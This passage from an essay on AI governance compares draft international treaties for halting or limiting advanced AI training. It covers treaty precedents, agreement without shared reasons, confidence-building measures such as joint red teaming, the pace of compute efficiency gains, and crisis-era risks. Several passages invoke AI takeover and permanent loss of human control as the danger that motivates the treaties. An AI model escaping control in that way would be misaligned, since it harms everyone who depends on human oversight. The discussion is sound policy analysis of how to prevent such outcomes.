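Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for nearly every article. The preamble follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The limits on training follow a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a promise not to interfere with spy satellites comes from a 1972 treaty on missile defence. They caution that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective".

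These borrowings could help with clearance. A foreign ministry's lawyers would recognise the clause on withdrawal, and an official who doubted that states would ever accept challenge inspections (checks of suspected sites at short notice) could look at the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for them. But Scher and colleagues say that their conditions for leaving go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties, and they expect the ban on research to be controversial. Departments would probably object most to these parts, because they have the least precedent.

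A borrowed clause can also work differently in its new setting. In the superintelligence agreement, a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres. Both would still have information from their own intelligence services and all the data that the agreement's technical staff collected. But the same problem of the veto divided the atomic talks in 1946.

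Both drafts also show signs of the old template, because they contain little like Norland's computing quota. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the most promising incentives for joining a treaty, but their recommended provisions include neither. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a possible inducement, but most of their draft's articles cover limits, monitoring and enforcement. A ministry that started from either text would have a good list of things to inspect but little to offer in exchange.

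Drafters could guard against this by writing the exchange first and then borrowing clauses to carry it out. They could also make the parts depend on each other, so that the laboratory opened only once Norland had delivered the computing time. If an official then moved the quota to an annex, the rest of the text would no longer work.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People can agree on what to do without agreeing why. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend it when people share an urgent practical problem but have a disagreement that looks impossible to settle soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a success of this approach. They propose it for AI policy researchers, some of whom worry mainly about present harms and others about more advanced systems, but governments could use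 the same method.

Norland might want advance notice of large training runs because it fears losing control of AI, while Sudland wants it because it fears a surprise attack. Neither has to accept the other's fear to agree to a rule about who gives notice, of what and when. Likewise, a country's defence and science ministries could both approve the rule without first writing a joint threat assessment, which might take a year and end in stalemate.

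The superintelligence agreement would require more than this, because governments would have to declare in its preamble their alarm that superintelligence would lead to the deaths of all people. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and misuse, and that people who don't fear an AI takeover might support it for those reasons. If the preamble gave no reasons for the halt, governments that don't fear a takeover could sign too.

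Stix and Maas warn that an agreement reached this way can be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far the parties agree. Suppose developers learn to train powerful models with much less computation. Norland would want to lower the threshold for giving notice, but Sudland might object if the smaller models had no military use. The two governments would then have the argument they had avoided at the start, and the treaty would depend on the result.

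Negotiators can also agree on something too vague to act on. Stix and Maas contrast a scheme that certifies AI products after named safety tests with a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development. With the statement, the deeper disagreements would stay hidden and no one would know what to do. The US-China understanding on human involvement in military decisions looks closer to the vague statement.

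### Small first steps

Confidence-building measures are actions that make rivals more predictable to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental conflict. During the Cold War, rival governments set up direct phone lines, invited observers to military exercises and agreed on how their warships should behave when they met at sea. These measures did not require either side to trust the other's intentions.

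Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, report on a workshop that OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held to find equivalents for AI. Besides crisis hotlines and the sharing of incidents, participants suggested:

- published descriptions of what a model can do and what risks its developers found
- labels or hidden marks that show where a piece of content came from
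- joint attempts to make models misbehave, known as red teaming
- joint crisis exercises
- shared data and tests for evaluating models

Most of these avoid the vetoes that a treaty faces. They are often voluntary, so an American president would not need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and two governments could begin without waiting for a hundred others. Companies could start some of them without any government. Shoker and colleagues also argue that safety research is separate enough from performance research for rivals to share the first and keep the second secret. If so, a security service would have less reason to object, though a test for dangerous biological knowledge could also show a rival what to aim for.

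The same features make the measures weak. A government that can join without a vote can usually leave without one. Measures run by companies do not bind the state. Several people who wrote the report worked for AI companies, which would rather publish descriptions of their models than stop training them. The measures also do not limit what anyone may build. Shoker and colleagues present them as a complement to formal rules, and say they can start small and grow into such rules later.

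### How ambitious should the first step be?

Some researchers think governments become capable of large steps by taking small ones. Scholefield and colleagues review a group of proposals to strengthen the existing mix of voluntary codes, standards bodies and summits, on the grounds that a treaty would take too long to negotiate. These proposals cite climate change, where treaties, scientific panels and smaller groups of states operate side by side. Wilkinson and colleagues find this example less encouraging, because climate commitments have so far fallen short of what the problem requires. They also doubt that better summits or clearer principles will lead to strong rules for the most advanced AI.

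Small steps may use up the attention needed for a larger one. Ministers who have just announced a dialogue can tell voters they have dealt with the matter, and Jupille and colleagues' theory predicts that a government that finds the result good enough will stop looking for a better one. Stix and Maas similarly worry that early agreement on one policy might end the discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

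Scher and colleagues make the most precise case against delay. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At present, 16 H100 chips running at full speed would need about two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. After three years at that rate, the same chips could train an equally able model in about 27 days. Limits on large clusters would then cover much less training, and inspectors would have to monitor far more computers, eventually including ordinary people's. This is why the agreement restricts research as well as chips.

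This makes a gradual route riskier than its chance of success suggests. Suppose a treaty has to pass through three stages, each of which takes 18 months and has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance of completing all three is 34 per cent, which may be much higher than the chance of getting the full treaty at once. But the three stages would take four and a half years, and by then developers would need less than a hundredth of the original computation, so the full treaty might no longer work.

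A pause by one country would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates date from 2025, and progress in training methods could speed up or slow down.

The size of a first step seems to matter less than whether it produces something a stronger agreement would need. A register of AI chips would be useful under almost any later treaty, and so would a joint trial of methods for checking what chips are doing. Both are modest steps that don't commit a government to a limit. A declaration of shared principles is also modest, but it would leave negotiators in much the same place as before. On this view, the early stages that Scher and colleagues propose are worth attempting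 even for governments that expect to reject the final agreement, because these stages would keep it available as an option for longer.

### What could go wrong in a crisis

Frightened governments can adopt bad rules quickly. The superintelligence agreement would authorise any member to sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities as a last resort, and would ask members not to treat such an attack as aggression. The attacker would have to state its purpose and stop when the danger is over. The Executive Council would then review the attack, but because it acts by consensus, a member could block a finding against itself. Governments might be able to use this clause as a deterrent if they negotiated it calmly, but it could help start a war if they adopted it a week after a disaster, while looking for somebody to blame.

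Drafting in advance should reduce this danger, because officials have time to add expiry dates and limits on emergency powers. But anyone can prepare a text, and the first one to reach a minister may come from the group with the most lawyers. Wilkinson and colleagues expect that whoever is ready will shape the rules that follow a crisis, and this applies as much to an AI company that wants to keep competitors out, or a ministry that wants new surveillance powers, as to people who want a fair treaty.

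A fast failure might leave no time to adopt an agreement. The financial crisis lasted long enough for governments to hold summits, whereas WannaCry did most of its damage in a day. For fast failures, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend tools that need no negotiation, such as switches that shut a system down and "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when it starts producing dangerous material. These would help with a system that its developers can still control. If people had permanently lost control, states would have no later chance to adopt the draft treaty. Preparing for a crisis therefore does little about the risk that most worries Scher and colleagues, who want training to stop before anyone has built a dangerous system. The conditional treaty addresses that risk better, as long as states have joined it before the dangerous model appears and the tests detect the danger.

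Finally, the crisis may not be the one the drafters expected. Both draft treaties mainly regulate the training of large models, so they would be of little use if thousands of small trading programs caused a market crash, or if criminals attacked a power grid with a model already on sale. This is why Wilkinson and colleagues want texts made of separate parts. But if governments can choose among the parts, each department can leave out the ones it dislikes. Norland's trade ministry would keep the inspections and drop the computing quota, and Sudland would be offered the same treaty it had already refused.
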